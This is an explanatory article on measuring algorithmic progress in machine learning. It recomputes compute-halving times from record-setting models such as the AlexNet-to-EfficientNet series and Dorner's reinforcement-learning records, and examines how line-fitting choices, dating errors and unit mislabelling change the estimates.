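# Estimating how fast training compute requirements fall from a few record-setting models

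## The compute record for matching AlexNet

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given level of performance with less computation. AI systems also get better because chips get faster and developers buy more of them, which increases the amount of computation available. The pace of algorithmic progress is often stated as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the computation needed for a fixed result to fall by half.

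In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI made an early and influential estimate that the training compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. They compared neural networks that classify photographs, starting with AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. In 2019, EfficientNet matched its accuracy with 44 times less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, still found only a few studies of algorithmic progress in machine learning, with this one notable among them. Hernandez and Brown also published their measurements, so anyone can redo the estimate.

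### From a target score to a halving time

The method starts with a target score that every model in the comparison must reach on the same benchmark. Hernandez and Brown used 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million for training. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

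If every model has to reach the same score, models can be compared by the training compute each one uses to get there. Researchers mostly report improvements in accuracy and ignore compute, so a gain of one percentage point may come from a cleverer design or simply from a bigger training run. Accuracy gains are also hard to compare with one another. In Hernandez and Brown's example, going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%.

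Training compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, usually abbreviated FLOP (for floating-point operation), used to train a model until it reaches AlexNet's accuracy. Training proceeds in epochs, each one a pass through all the training photographs. A strong model may reach that accuracy after a few epochs and then train for dozens more, which are not counted.

Most new models do not reduce the compute needed to reach an old score, since their designers usually aim for a higher one. The method therefore tracks a running minimum, the lowest compute measured so far at each date. A model is a record if it reached the target score with less measured compute than every earlier model. AlexNet, the first model in the series, is a record by default, and each later record appears on a graph of the running minimum as a step down.

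To get a rate out of the staircase, one assumes that the compute needed for the target falls exponentially:

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/H)

Here C₀ is the compute needed at the start, t is the time since then and H is the halving time. When t equals H, the exponent is −1 and the compute is half of C₀; when t equals 2H, it is a quarter. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

log₂ C(t) = log₂ C₀ − t/H

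This is the equation of a straight line with slope −1/H. A constant halving time therefore appears as a straight descending line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, and a steeper line means a shorter halving time. Each unit down on the base-2 scale is one halving of compute.

The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in the 84 months between AlexNet and EfficientNet. That is log₂ 44, or about 5.46, halvings, so compute halved every 15.4 months on average. The published 16 months is closer to what a straight line through all six records gives, though AlexNet and EfficientNet strongly affect that line too.

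### How Hernandez and Brown took the measurements

Hernandez and Brown compared sixteen models from thirteen papers. They retrained nearly all the networks instead of relying on the compute figures in those papers. Most of the code came from the example models in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and the code for MobileNet and ShuffleNet came from other public re-implementations.

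They trained every model with nearly the same settings, processing 256 images at a time with the same optimization method and a schedule of 90 epochs. The initial learning rate, which sets how far the network's weights move at each step, was 0.1 for most models and 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG, two older designs. They did little tuning, trying other learning rates only on ResNet-18, where PyTorch's suggested values worked best. But they smoothed the learning-rate schedule for every model except AlexNet, and this change often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

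EfficientNet, the model at the low end of the series, is an exception to this procedure. Its figures, unlike those of the other fifteen models, came from correspondence with its designers. One of them, Mingxing Tan, ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up phase.

The target score also comes from a re-trained AlexNet. The original paper reported 83.0%, while the PyTorch version reaches 79.1%. Using the lower figure makes sense because it let Hernandez and Brown test all their re-trained models the same way, on a single central crop of each photograph. But it makes the result depend on how long AlexNet trained. The network needed all 90 epochs to reach 79.1%, though it had reached 78.8% after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its designers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, which over the same seven years is a halving time of about 17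 months.

For each model, they then multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in an epoch and the number of epochs the model took to match AlexNet. The table below lists the results roughly in order of date. Exact dates for the six records come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public repository that accompanied the study ("SOTA" means "state of the art"). The other ten models have only a year, taken from the study's citations.

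| Model | Date | Epochs to target | Billion operations per image | Compute (10¹⁵ operations) | Compute (teraflop/s-days) | Record? (reduction since AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 3.1 | Yes (1×) |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 367.7 | 4.3 | No |
| GoogLeNet | 17 September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 0.71 | Yes (4.3×) |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 | 15 | 1.70 | 97.9 | 1.1 | No |
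| ResNet-34 | 2015 | 9 | 3.43 | 118.5 | 1.4 | No |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 118.6 | 1.4 | No |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 2016 | 53 | 0.36 | 73.1 | 0.85 | No |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2016 | 7 | 11.46 | 308.0 | 3.6 | No |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2016 | 7 | 4.29 | 115.3 | 1.3 | No |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 8 | 2.70 | 82.9 | 0.96 | No |
| MobileNet v1 | 17 April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 0.28 | Yes (11×) |
| ShuffleNet v1 (1x) | 3 July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 0.15 | Yes (21×) |
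| MobileNet v2 | 2018 | 16 | 0.33 | 20.2 | 0.23 | No |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1x) | 30 June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 0.12 | Yes (25×) |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5x) | 2018 | 13 | 0.31 | 15.4 | 0.18 | No |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 28 May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 0.069 | Yes (44×) |

The missing months do not affect which models are records. VGG-11 used more compute than AlexNet, so it could not have been a record at any point in 2014, and every model from 2015 and 2016 used more than GoogLeNet. The repository dates *ShuffleNet V2* (2018) up to a month before it appeared in July 2018, which makes little difference over a span of seven years.

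The records are unevenly spaced over time. No model set a new record for 31 months after GoogLeNet, although the table includes seven models from that period. MobileNet and ShuffleNet then set records within eleven weeks of each other, together cutting the compute needed to match AlexNet almost fivefold.

The models also saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times more operations per image. ShuffleNet v1 needed 3.8 times fewer epochs and 5.5 times fewer operations per image, while EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per image. Hernandez and Brown attribute the overall gain to a handful of ideas, including sparser connections, batch normalization (which keeps the signals between layers in a stable range) and automated search for good designs. They did not measure how much each idea contributed.

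In their headline, they compare the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware, which they take as a doubling every two years, or a factor of 11 over seven years. They also tried a harder target on the same benchmark, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy, and got a halving time of 17 months. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but the second compares only two models, one of them again from the EfficientNet family.

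### The units in the published table

The compute column in the original appendix is mislabelled. Its heading is "teraflop/s-days", but its values are in units of 10¹⁵ operations. A teraflop/s-day is 10¹² operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations. Taking the heading literally would turn AlexNet's entry of 266.1 into 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 86 times too many.

The formula beneath the appendix table does not reproduce the column either. It multiplies epochs, operations per image and images per epoch, which for AlexNet gives

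90 × (0.77 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.87 × 10¹⁶ operations.

That is a third of the right number, because the operations per image in the table cover only the forward pass, in which the network turns a photograph into a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations. (In the small network that *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks?* examines, the ratio is two to one in every layer except the first, where it is one to one.) Training therefore takes about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. Multiplying by three gives 2.66 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, or 3.1 teraflop/s-days, which is the value in OpenAI's repository. All sixteen rows of the appendix are consistent with this factor of three, apart from rounding.

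OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier analysis of compute use in large training runs, puts AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Most of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's figure comes from how each counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. The earlier analysis counts this step as two operations, as does Epoch AI's guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Hernandez and Brown seem to have counted it as one.

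A factor that applies equally to every model doesn't change the halving time, because it moves the whole line up or down on the logarithmic graph without changing its slope. It matters only when comparing these figures with compute estimates from other sources.

### What people use the rate for

The main use of the AlexNet record is to combine algorithmic progress with growth in hardware and spending. Hernandez and Brown did this through effective compute, which is the amount of computation developers would have needed if they had only scaled up an earlier year's methods. OpenAI had earlier estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold in the same years, and multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative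 than the rest, with good reason, because it applies a rate from one image benchmark to systems that play Go or translate text.

Forecasters also need these rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, leading developers can reach new capabilities sooner and others can copy them sooner. The rate also matters to the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research improve AI software faster and faster. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the implications for that debate depend on exactly how one measures algorithmic progress.

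Estimates of the halving time differ widely. A halving time of 16 months means that the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model instead of a record series and got about 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published an analysis that uses records again. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws lines through the record-setting language models of 2023 to 2025 and finds halving times of 2 to 2.9 months. Those lines also rest on very few models, since no capability level in the main results of the full version has more than eight records, and some have two. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, gives a personal best guess of around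 a factor of ten per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that lines through a handful of points give very noisy estimates.

The AlexNet series has not grown. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would track efficiency records publicly and invited other researchers to submit theirs, but as of January 2025 its repository had last been changed on 1 June 2020. Hernandez and Brown listed the small number of data points first among their major limitations, because they were concerned about whether the rate would hold for other tasks. Six records in seven years may also be too few to estimate the rate precisely for matching AlexNet.

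## Fitting a line to six records, and how much each model counts

The usual way to get a single rate from several records is least squares. On a graph of log₂ compute against date, this method picks the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Because the vertical axis is logarithmic, a twofold error counts the same for AlexNet, at 266 × 10¹⁵ operations, as for EfficientNet, at 6 × 10¹⁵.

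Let t be a record's date in years since AlexNet and y the base-2 logarithm of its compute, in units of 10¹⁵ operations. With t̄ and ȳ for the averages over the six records, the slope of the line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t̄ is 4.22 years, which falls in August 2016, and ȳ is 4.71.

| Record | t | y | t − t̄ | y − ȳ | Product | (t − t̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 | 8.06 | −4.22 | 3.34 | −14.10 | 17.81 |
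| GoogLeNet | 2.29 | 5.94 | −1.93 | 1.23 | −2.36 | 3.71 |
| MobileNet v1 | 4.88 | 4.58 | 0.66 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 5.09 | 3.69 | 0.87 | −1.03 | −0.89 | 0.75 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 6.08 | 3.43 | 1.86 | −1.28 | −2.38 | 3.45 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.77 | −2.13 | −5.89 | 7.65 |
| Sum (before rounding) | | | | | −25.71 | 33.81 |

The slope is −25.71/33.81, or −0.760, which means the compute requirement halves 0.760 times a year. Twelve months divided by 0.760 gives a halving time of 15.8 months, which rounds to the published 16. (OpenAI's more heavily rounded figures in teraflop/s-days give 15.7.) The line starts at 243 × 10¹⁵ operations in June 2012, a little below AlexNet, and ends at 6.1 × 10¹⁵ in May 2019, a little above EfficientNet. It falls 40-fold while the measurements fall 44-fold, so its halving time is slightly longer than the 15.4 months given by the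 two end points alone.

AlexNet accounts for more than half of both sums in the table. It is the earliest model by more than two years, and the formula multiplies each record's compute by its distance from the average date.

### Leverage and influence

Leverage measures how strongly a record's position in time lets it pull the line. For record i among n records it is

hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

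AlexNet's leverage is 1/6 + 17.81/33.81, or 0.69. If its measured compute went up by one halving, the line at AlexNet's date would go up by 0.69 of a halving. The formula doesn't use the compute values, so one can work out the leverages before anyone has trained a model. For a straight line they always add up to two, so the average over six models is one third. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely at any point with more than twice the average leverage, and AlexNet is just over that limit.

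Influence is how much the slope changes when one removes the record. It depends on leverage and also on how far the record lies from the line:

change in slope = (tᵢ − t̄) · eᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ) · Σ(t − t̄)²]

where eᵢ is the record's vertical distance from the line, in halvings. The next table gives the leverage, this distance and the halving time from the other five records.

| Record | Leverage | Distance from line (halvings) | Halving time without it (months) |
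|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.69 | +0.13 | 17.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | −0.24 | 15.4 |
| MobileNet v1 | 0.18 | +0.37 | 15.6 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 0.19 | −0.37 | 16.0 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.27 | +0.13 | 15.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.39 | −0.03 | 15.9 |

EfficientNet has the second-highest leverage but the least influence. It lies almost exactly on the line that the other five records define, so removing it changes the halving time by less than a tenth of a month. MobileNet and ShuffleNet v1 lie furthest from the line, each off by nearly 30%, but their dates are close to the average, so they can't change its slope much.

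AlexNet's measured compute is only 10% above the line, but this is misleading because including AlexNet in the fit pulls the line towards it. If the line is fitted to the other five records and extended back to 2012, AlexNet is 35% above it. EfficientNet is 3% below a line fitted without EfficientNet.

EfficientNet's small influence also depends on AlexNet being in the data. Without AlexNet, the halving time is 17.0 months, and removing EfficientNet as well raises it to 17.8. Removing one record at a time doesn't show this, because when either end point is removed, the other still constrains the line.

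The six halving times in the table range from 15.4 to 17.0 months. Any two of the six lines share four of their five records, so this range is not a confidence interval.

### When an end point is wrong

A badly measured record is a more practical worry than a missing one, and leverage matters here even for a point that lies on the line. The fitted halving time would be 18.9 months if AlexNet had really needed half the compute in the table, and 13.6 months if it had needed twice as much. The same error in MobileNet would move the halving time by only 0.4 months either way.

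AlexNet is a real example. After epoch 62, it trained for another 28 epochs to gain its last 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown used the original schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, so epoch 62 came just after the second cut. That probably explains why accuracy was already so close to its final value. If training had stopped there, the line through all six records would give a halving time of 17.3 months instead of 15.8.

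So a training choice made in 2012, without efficiency measurement in mind, shifts the estimate by a month and a half. This happens because the method uses AlexNet's own final accuracy as the target. AlexNet's learning curve is nearly flat at that point, so a slightly higher target takes many more epochs to reach. Later models pass the same accuracy early in training, when they are still improving quickly. Hernandez and Brown mentioned the problem but saw no way to fix it without making the measurement much harder to explain.

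They also gave two reasons to think the true gain is larger than 44-fold. The AlexNet they trained probably had better starting weights than the original, which would make the 2012 figure too low. And only AlexNet was designed and tuned for AlexNet-level accuracy, so tuning the later models for that target could have reduced their compute. Correcting for either effect would shorten the halving time, but nobody has measured them, so it is unclear whether they outweigh the 62-epoch effect.

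At the other end of the series, EfficientNet's figure depends on four epochs of training. Its designers normally raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, longer than the whole run to the target. The comparison used a one-epoch warm-up instead. Counting in whole epochs is also imprecise for such a short run. If the network passed 79.1% soon after the end of the third epoch, its compute was closer to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations than to 6.0 × 10¹⁵, and the halving time would be about 15.1 months.

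Suppose instead that EfficientNet had needed twice the compute in the table, or 12 × 10¹⁵ operations. Fitting the line with that value gives 17.7 months. But ShuffleNet v2 had already reached the target with 10.8 × 10¹⁵, so EfficientNet would no longer be a record, and the other five records give 15.9 months. As the supposed error grows, the estimate rises to 17.4 months, then drops to 15.9 once EfficientNet is no longer a record. A record series can therefore hide a large error in its last model, and an analyst who tests such errors has to check each time which models still count as records.

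The estimate also depends on the date assigned to each model. The repository dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012, but the conference that published the paper took place that December. Using the conference date shortens the halving time to 14.9 months. By comparison, correcting the date of *ShuffleNet V2* by a month changes the halving time by less than a tenth of a month.

### ResNet-50 to EfficientNet

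Two points determine a line exactly. Each then has a leverage of 1, neither can lie off the line, and there is nothing left over to show that one of them is wrong. The halving time is the time between the two models divided by the number of halvings:

H = T / log₂(C₁/C₂)

A twofold error in either model's training compute adds or removes one halving, which matters much more when the two models are only three halvings apart than when they are many apart.

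Hernandez and Brown's estimate for the harder 92.9% target is of this kind, comparing ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-b1, the next size up from the b0 model in the AlexNet series. They reported a tenfold gain over four years and a halving time of 17 months. Because this was close to the 16 months for the AlexNet series, they took it as a sign that the rate does not depend much on the chosen accuracy.

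The three published numbers are inconsistent. A tenfold reduction is 3.32 halvings, so four years would give a halving time of 14.4 months rather than 17. Elsewhere in the paper, Hernandez and Brown compared how much compute ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0 need to classify one photograph after training. They again found a tenfold gain, but over three and a half years, and reported a halving time of 13 months. Most of the difference between 13 and 17 months therefore comes from the dates.

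OpenAI's repository dates ResNet-50 to 10 January 2015, but the paper it links to, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the model, appeared on 10 December of that year. The dates in the repository's other two-point series are also wrong. It dates their older models to 10 January 2014 and 26 January 2016 and their shared newer model to 12 January 2017, but the papers appeared on 10 September 2014, 26 September 2016 and 12 June 2017. In every case the day and year are right but the month is given as January, which looks like a data-entry error. The six AlexNet records don't have this problem.

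The compute figures are also in doubt. The repository lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a 23-fold reduction, but the next column of the same table gives the reduction as 10-fold.

The smaller figure seems to be the wrong one. EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs to reach the target, and *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) gives its compute as 0.70 billion operations per image. Multiplying these by the 1.28 million images in an epoch gives 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 0.74 teraflop/s-days. That almost exactly matches the listed 0.75, but it leaves out the factor of three for training. Including that factor gives about 2.2 teraflop/s-days. Tripling the listed 0.75 makes the gain 7.6-fold.

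ResNet-50's figure of 17 teraflop/s-days is also a little high. By the formula behind the AlexNet series, that much compute corresponds to 99 epochs of training, but the standard schedule has 90. Training for 90 epochs takes 15.4 teraflop/s-days, which reduces the gain to 7.0-fold. The next table shows the halving time under each reading.

| Reading of the compute figures | Gain | Halving time, January 2015 start (months) | Halving time, December 2015 start (months) |
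|---|---|---|---|
| Published factor | 10× | 15.8 | 12.5 |
| Repository entries as listed | 23× | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| EfficientNet-b1 entry tripled | 7.6× | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Both models recomputed, 90 and 71 epochs | 7.0× | 18.7 | 14.8 |

The halving time ranges from 9 to 19 months, and none of the eight combinations gives the published 17. The bottom right entry has the best support, since it uses the right date and the same counting rule for both models. Its halving time of 14.8 months is still close to the AlexNet rate, so Hernandez and Brown's conclusion may well hold. But the errors in the date and in the compute change the halving time in opposite directions, and correcting only one would have made the two rates look quite different.

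Even this version might not hold for a second pair of models. Hernandez and Brown's ResNet-50 run ended at 92.8%, just short of the target, so the older model is again on the flat end of its learning curve. The choice of EfficientNet-b1 also matters, because Tan and Le report a final accuracy of 93.3% for the smaller b0, which is above the target too. Since b0 needs only 0.39 billion operations per image, it would have reached the target with less compute than b1 if it had got there within 127 epochs.

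### Two translation records and one Transformer

Hernandez and Brown found much faster progress in machine translation. Both of their comparisons use a standard English-to-French test set and the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine's output overlaps with human translations. Both end with a model from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer architecture on which later language models were built.

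The first comparison starts from *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Seq2Seq, 2014), which reached a BLEU score of 34.8. The smaller of two Transformers matched this score about 20% of the way through its training, with 61 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown gave a halving time of 6 months, but with the correct dates it is 5.6 months. The second comparison starts from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (GNMT, 2016). The larger Transformer matched its score 68% of the way through training, with 9 times less compute. The published halving time is 4 months, but with the correct dates the two papers are less than nine months apart and the halving time is 2.7 months.

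Both of these signs of fast progress depend on the Transformer, so they are not independent. *Attention Is All You Need* also lists the full training compute of other systems for the same language pair, which was 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations for GNMT, 1.2 × 10²⁰ for a network that divides the work among specialized sub-networks, and 1.5 × 10²⁰ for a convolutional network. Without the Transformer, the largest reduction from GNMT in that list is about 1.2-fold. An analyst's estimate of the gain at this level would therefore have risen from almost nothing in May 2017 to ninefold a month later.

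The compute figures are also much rougher than those for image models, because nobody retrained the translation systems under common conditions. For one Seq2Seq network, OpenAI estimated 7,300 × 10¹⁵ operations by counting them and 8,100 × 10¹⁵ from the time the graphics chips ran, assuming they worked at a third of their top speed. The multiplication shown for the first method comes to about 11,100 × 10¹⁵, not 7,300 × 10¹⁵. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of up to threefold in this one figure could put the halving time anywhere from 4.4 to 7.6 months.

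Hernandez and Brown's starting value for Seq2Seq is about five times the higher estimate, because the score of 34.8 came from the combined predictions of five networks. The best single network scored only 30.6, so counting all five is correct under the rule. But this factor of five accounts for 2.3 of the 5.9 halvings, and combining networks can take a lot of compute to gain a few points. A single network with more training or a better size might have reached 34.8 with less compute, in which case some of the 61-fold gain comes from an inefficient starting point.

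The compute estimate for the larger Transformer depends on the counting method. *Attention Is All You Need* puts it at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, based on training time and chip speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, counts operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸, about a third as much. Using that count for the Transformer alone would turn the ninefold gain into a thirtyfold one and cut the halving time to 1.7 months. That would be a mistake, because GNMT's figure also comes from chip time, and an operation count might lower it too. With only two points, the result would not show that the analyst had mixed methods.

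Hernandez and Brown included two game-playing comparisons in the same table but marked them as a different kind of evidence, because each covers a short period and mostly one research group's work. AlphaZero matched the Go program AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute about a year later. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute, for a halving time of 25 days. The retraining came two months after the original system's championship match according to the paper, but three months after it according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, and three months would give a halving time of 39 days. Part of the fivefold saving isn't algorithmic, because the original system had to keep adapting to changes in the game during ten months of training, while the new one learned only the final version.

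## Three ways to turn a record series into data points

The halving time of 15.8 months comes from a line fitted to six points, one for each record. But the running minimum has a value on every day between June 2012 and May 2019, and models broke the record on only a few of those days. An analyst has to decide how much weight to give the periods between records.

The simplest choice is to fit the line only to the record-setting models. Technology forecasters have long done this. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, following a 2006 study by Koh and Magee, keeps only the best performance at each date. This helps when data are incomplete, because the analyst only has to find the best technologies. A longer gap between two records flattens the line, but the time after the last record has no effect on it.

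A second option is to plot the standing record at the date of every publication, including publications that did not break it. A period with many papers but no new record then appears as a row of points at the same height.

The third option is to fit the line to the whole staircase in continuous time, from the first model to a chosen end date. The sums in the least-squares formula then become integrals over a period of length T:

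b = ∫(t − T/2) y(t) dt / ∫(t − T/2)² dt

The denominator equals T³/12. Since y(t) changes only when a model sets a record, the numerator reduces to a sum over the drops, and the slope is

b = −(6/T³) Σ dⱼ tⱼ (T − tⱼ)

where dⱼ is the size of the drop at record j, in halvings, and tⱼ is its date counted from the first model. A drop halfway through the period counts most. A drop on the last day counts for nothing, because the staircase has spent no time at the new level. If no further record follows, the estimated halving time eventually grows with the square of T, so a period twice as long gives a halving time about four times as long.

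### Dorner's reinforcement-learning records

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used all three methods on the same data. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Dorner counted samples, which are steps of experience such as video game frames, and defined sample efficiency as one divided by the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a target score. Doubling sample efficiency therefore halves the samples needed.

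Sample and compute requirements can move in opposite directions. Re-tuned versions of an algorithm called Rainbow needed over ten times fewer samples, but one of them used 32 times more compute per sample. The fitting problem is still the same for both.

Dorner took the sample counts from training curves in published papers and did not retrain any algorithms. Dorner found the papers by searching Google Scholar and following citations, and dated each result by the first version of the paper that contained it. The study covers Atari games and two sets of simulated control tasks, in which a simple robot has to walk, run or spin an object.

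For Atari, the score is the median over 57 games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional game tester gets 100%. Thirteen algorithms had usable training curves. Dorner used the scores of four of them as targets: DQN from 2015, two improved versions (Double DQN and Dueling DQN), and C51 from 2017, which predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of their average. The table gives the doubling time of sample efficiency in months.

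| Target score | Records only | Every publication date | Whole staircase to 18 November 2019 | Whole staircase to 10 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8.2 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 1.2 | 17.8 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

At the C51 level, the slowest estimate is 35 times the fastest. The record at this level changed only once in three years. Working backwards from the doubling times, it fell between four- and fivefold about two and a half months after C51 appeared, which fits the publication of Rainbow in October 2017. (The caption of Dorner's table puts the earlier end date in 2018, but only the 2019 date in the column heading is consistent with 25.6 months.)

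The records-only line connects C51 to this one improvement and leaves out the 34 months that followed. The other methods include the plateau, so their results depend on how much of it they include. Moving the end date by less than nine months, with no new record, raises the estimate from 25.6 to 42.6 months. A single drop can't establish a rate, so it would be a mistake to pick one of the four numbers as the right one.

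It is also unclear whether the plateau is real. Dorner suspects that a noisy measurement may have held the record for too long. The series leaves out MuZero, a 2019 system that scored more than seven times the human level after 200 million frames, because there were no training curves for it.

Dorner preferred the second method for the main results because it accounts for stagnation and reduces the effect of single outliers. The published range of 10 to 18 months for Atari comes from that method. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research output, includes only one figure from the table. It lists the second method's 11 months for DQN as the doubling time for reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2019. The survey warns that its doubling times are coarse.

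### When the methods agree

Dorner found that the choice of method usually mattered less than the choice of task and target score. The next table shows doubling times in months for some of the control tasks.

| Task and target score | Records only | Every publication date | Whole staircase to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin, 800 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 6,000 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
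| Ant, 3,000 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Humanoid, 2,000 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 11.1 |

The methods give similar slopes when records are frequent and evenly spaced. If the record falls by the same factor at regular intervals, n times after the first model, a line through the records gives the true rate. If the staircase ends at the last record, its formula gives that rate multiplied by 1 − 1/n², which is only 4% too shallow with five drops. Using publication dates gives a similar slope if papers appear steadily, because each plateau then gets about the same number of points.

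Dorner observed that large differences arise when the records are few and early. Records-only fits then give fast doubling times despite long stagnation. Of the study's 26 combinations of task and score, the records-only doubling time is shorter than the one from publication dates in 19, equal in two and longer in five.

But the whole-staircase method doesn't always give the slowest estimate. It gave the fastest for most of the control tasks in which the system's only input is pixels. Dorner attributes this to a weak early baseline, an algorithm called D4PG. The first improvement over a weak baseline is a large drop, which the staircase then reflects for a long time.

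The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible, comes much closer to the ideal case. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that the competition has documented every record since 2024, including the design and the training curve. In the competition's medium-sized track, most records improve on the previous one by a modest factor. With a series like this, the choice among the three methods should matter little.

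### The ImageNet series under each method

The second method needs publication dates for the models that did not set records. Their papers first appeared online on 4 September 2014 (VGG), 10 December 2015 (ResNet), 24 February 2016 (SqueezeNet), 23 May 2016 (Wide ResNet), 25 August 2016 (DenseNet), 16 November 2016 (ResNeXt) and 13 January 2018 (MobileNet v2). With the six records, these models make thirteen points.

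| Method | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| Six records only | 15.8 |
| Standing record at thirteen publication dates | 14.2 |
| Whole staircase to EfficientNet, 28 May 2019 | 14.6 |
| Whole staircase to 1 June 2020 | 14.5 |
| Whole staircase to 1 June 2022, if no new record | 17.0 |
| Whole staircase to 1 June 2024, if no new record | 21.0 |

The second method gives a shorter halving time than the records alone, mostly because of VGG. VGG appeared thirteen days before GoogLeNet, while AlexNet still held the record, so it adds a second point at AlexNet's level more than two years after AlexNet, which makes the line steeper. The method also adds five papers from the 31-month plateau after GoogLeNet, but these have little effect because their dates are close to the average.

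If VGG had appeared the day after GoogLeNet, its point would be 2.1 halvings lower and the halving time would be 16.0 months. A two-week change in the date of a model that could never have set a record therefore moves the estimate by almost two months. Dorner calls this sensitivity a weakness of the method.

The result also depends on which non-records the analyst happens to include. Counting all sixteen models separately, so that ResNet contributes three points and ShuffleNet v2 two, gives an estimate of 14.0 months. The analyst could instead treat each non-record only as evidence that the model did not beat the record, without placing it at the record's level.

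The whole-staircase estimate barely changes in the year after EfficientNet. On the day EfficientNet appeared, its drop had no weight in the fit. Over the following year the drop gained weight while the plateau grew longer, and the two effects nearly cancelled, though after that the plateau would have the larger effect.

### The wait for the next record

A series that stops at its latest record includes only intervals that ended with an improvement. It leaves out the wait for the next record, although an analyst is usually partway through that wait and doesn't yet know how long it will be.

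On the day before MobileNet appeared in April 2017, the only ImageNet records were AlexNet and GoogLeNet. A line through them gave a halving time of 13.0 months, the same as in September 2014, even though 31 months had passed without a new record. Using publication dates would have given 22.7 months, and using the whole staircase would have given 18.5. Compared with the eventual records-only estimate of 15.8 months, the line through the two records made progress look too fast, and the two methods that counted the wait made it look too slow.

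Waits between records can be much longer than this. AI Impacts, a group that studies historical trends in technology, found that the land speed record went unbroken for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. A line drawn through only the records would have been the same in 1996 as in 1970.

The same problem affects the language-model estimates from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also use only records. At a score of 10 on MIRI's benchmark index, the dataset has three records between March 2023 and April 2024, and the line through them falls 70-fold a year. The data run to September 2025, but no model after April 2024 used less compute at that level.

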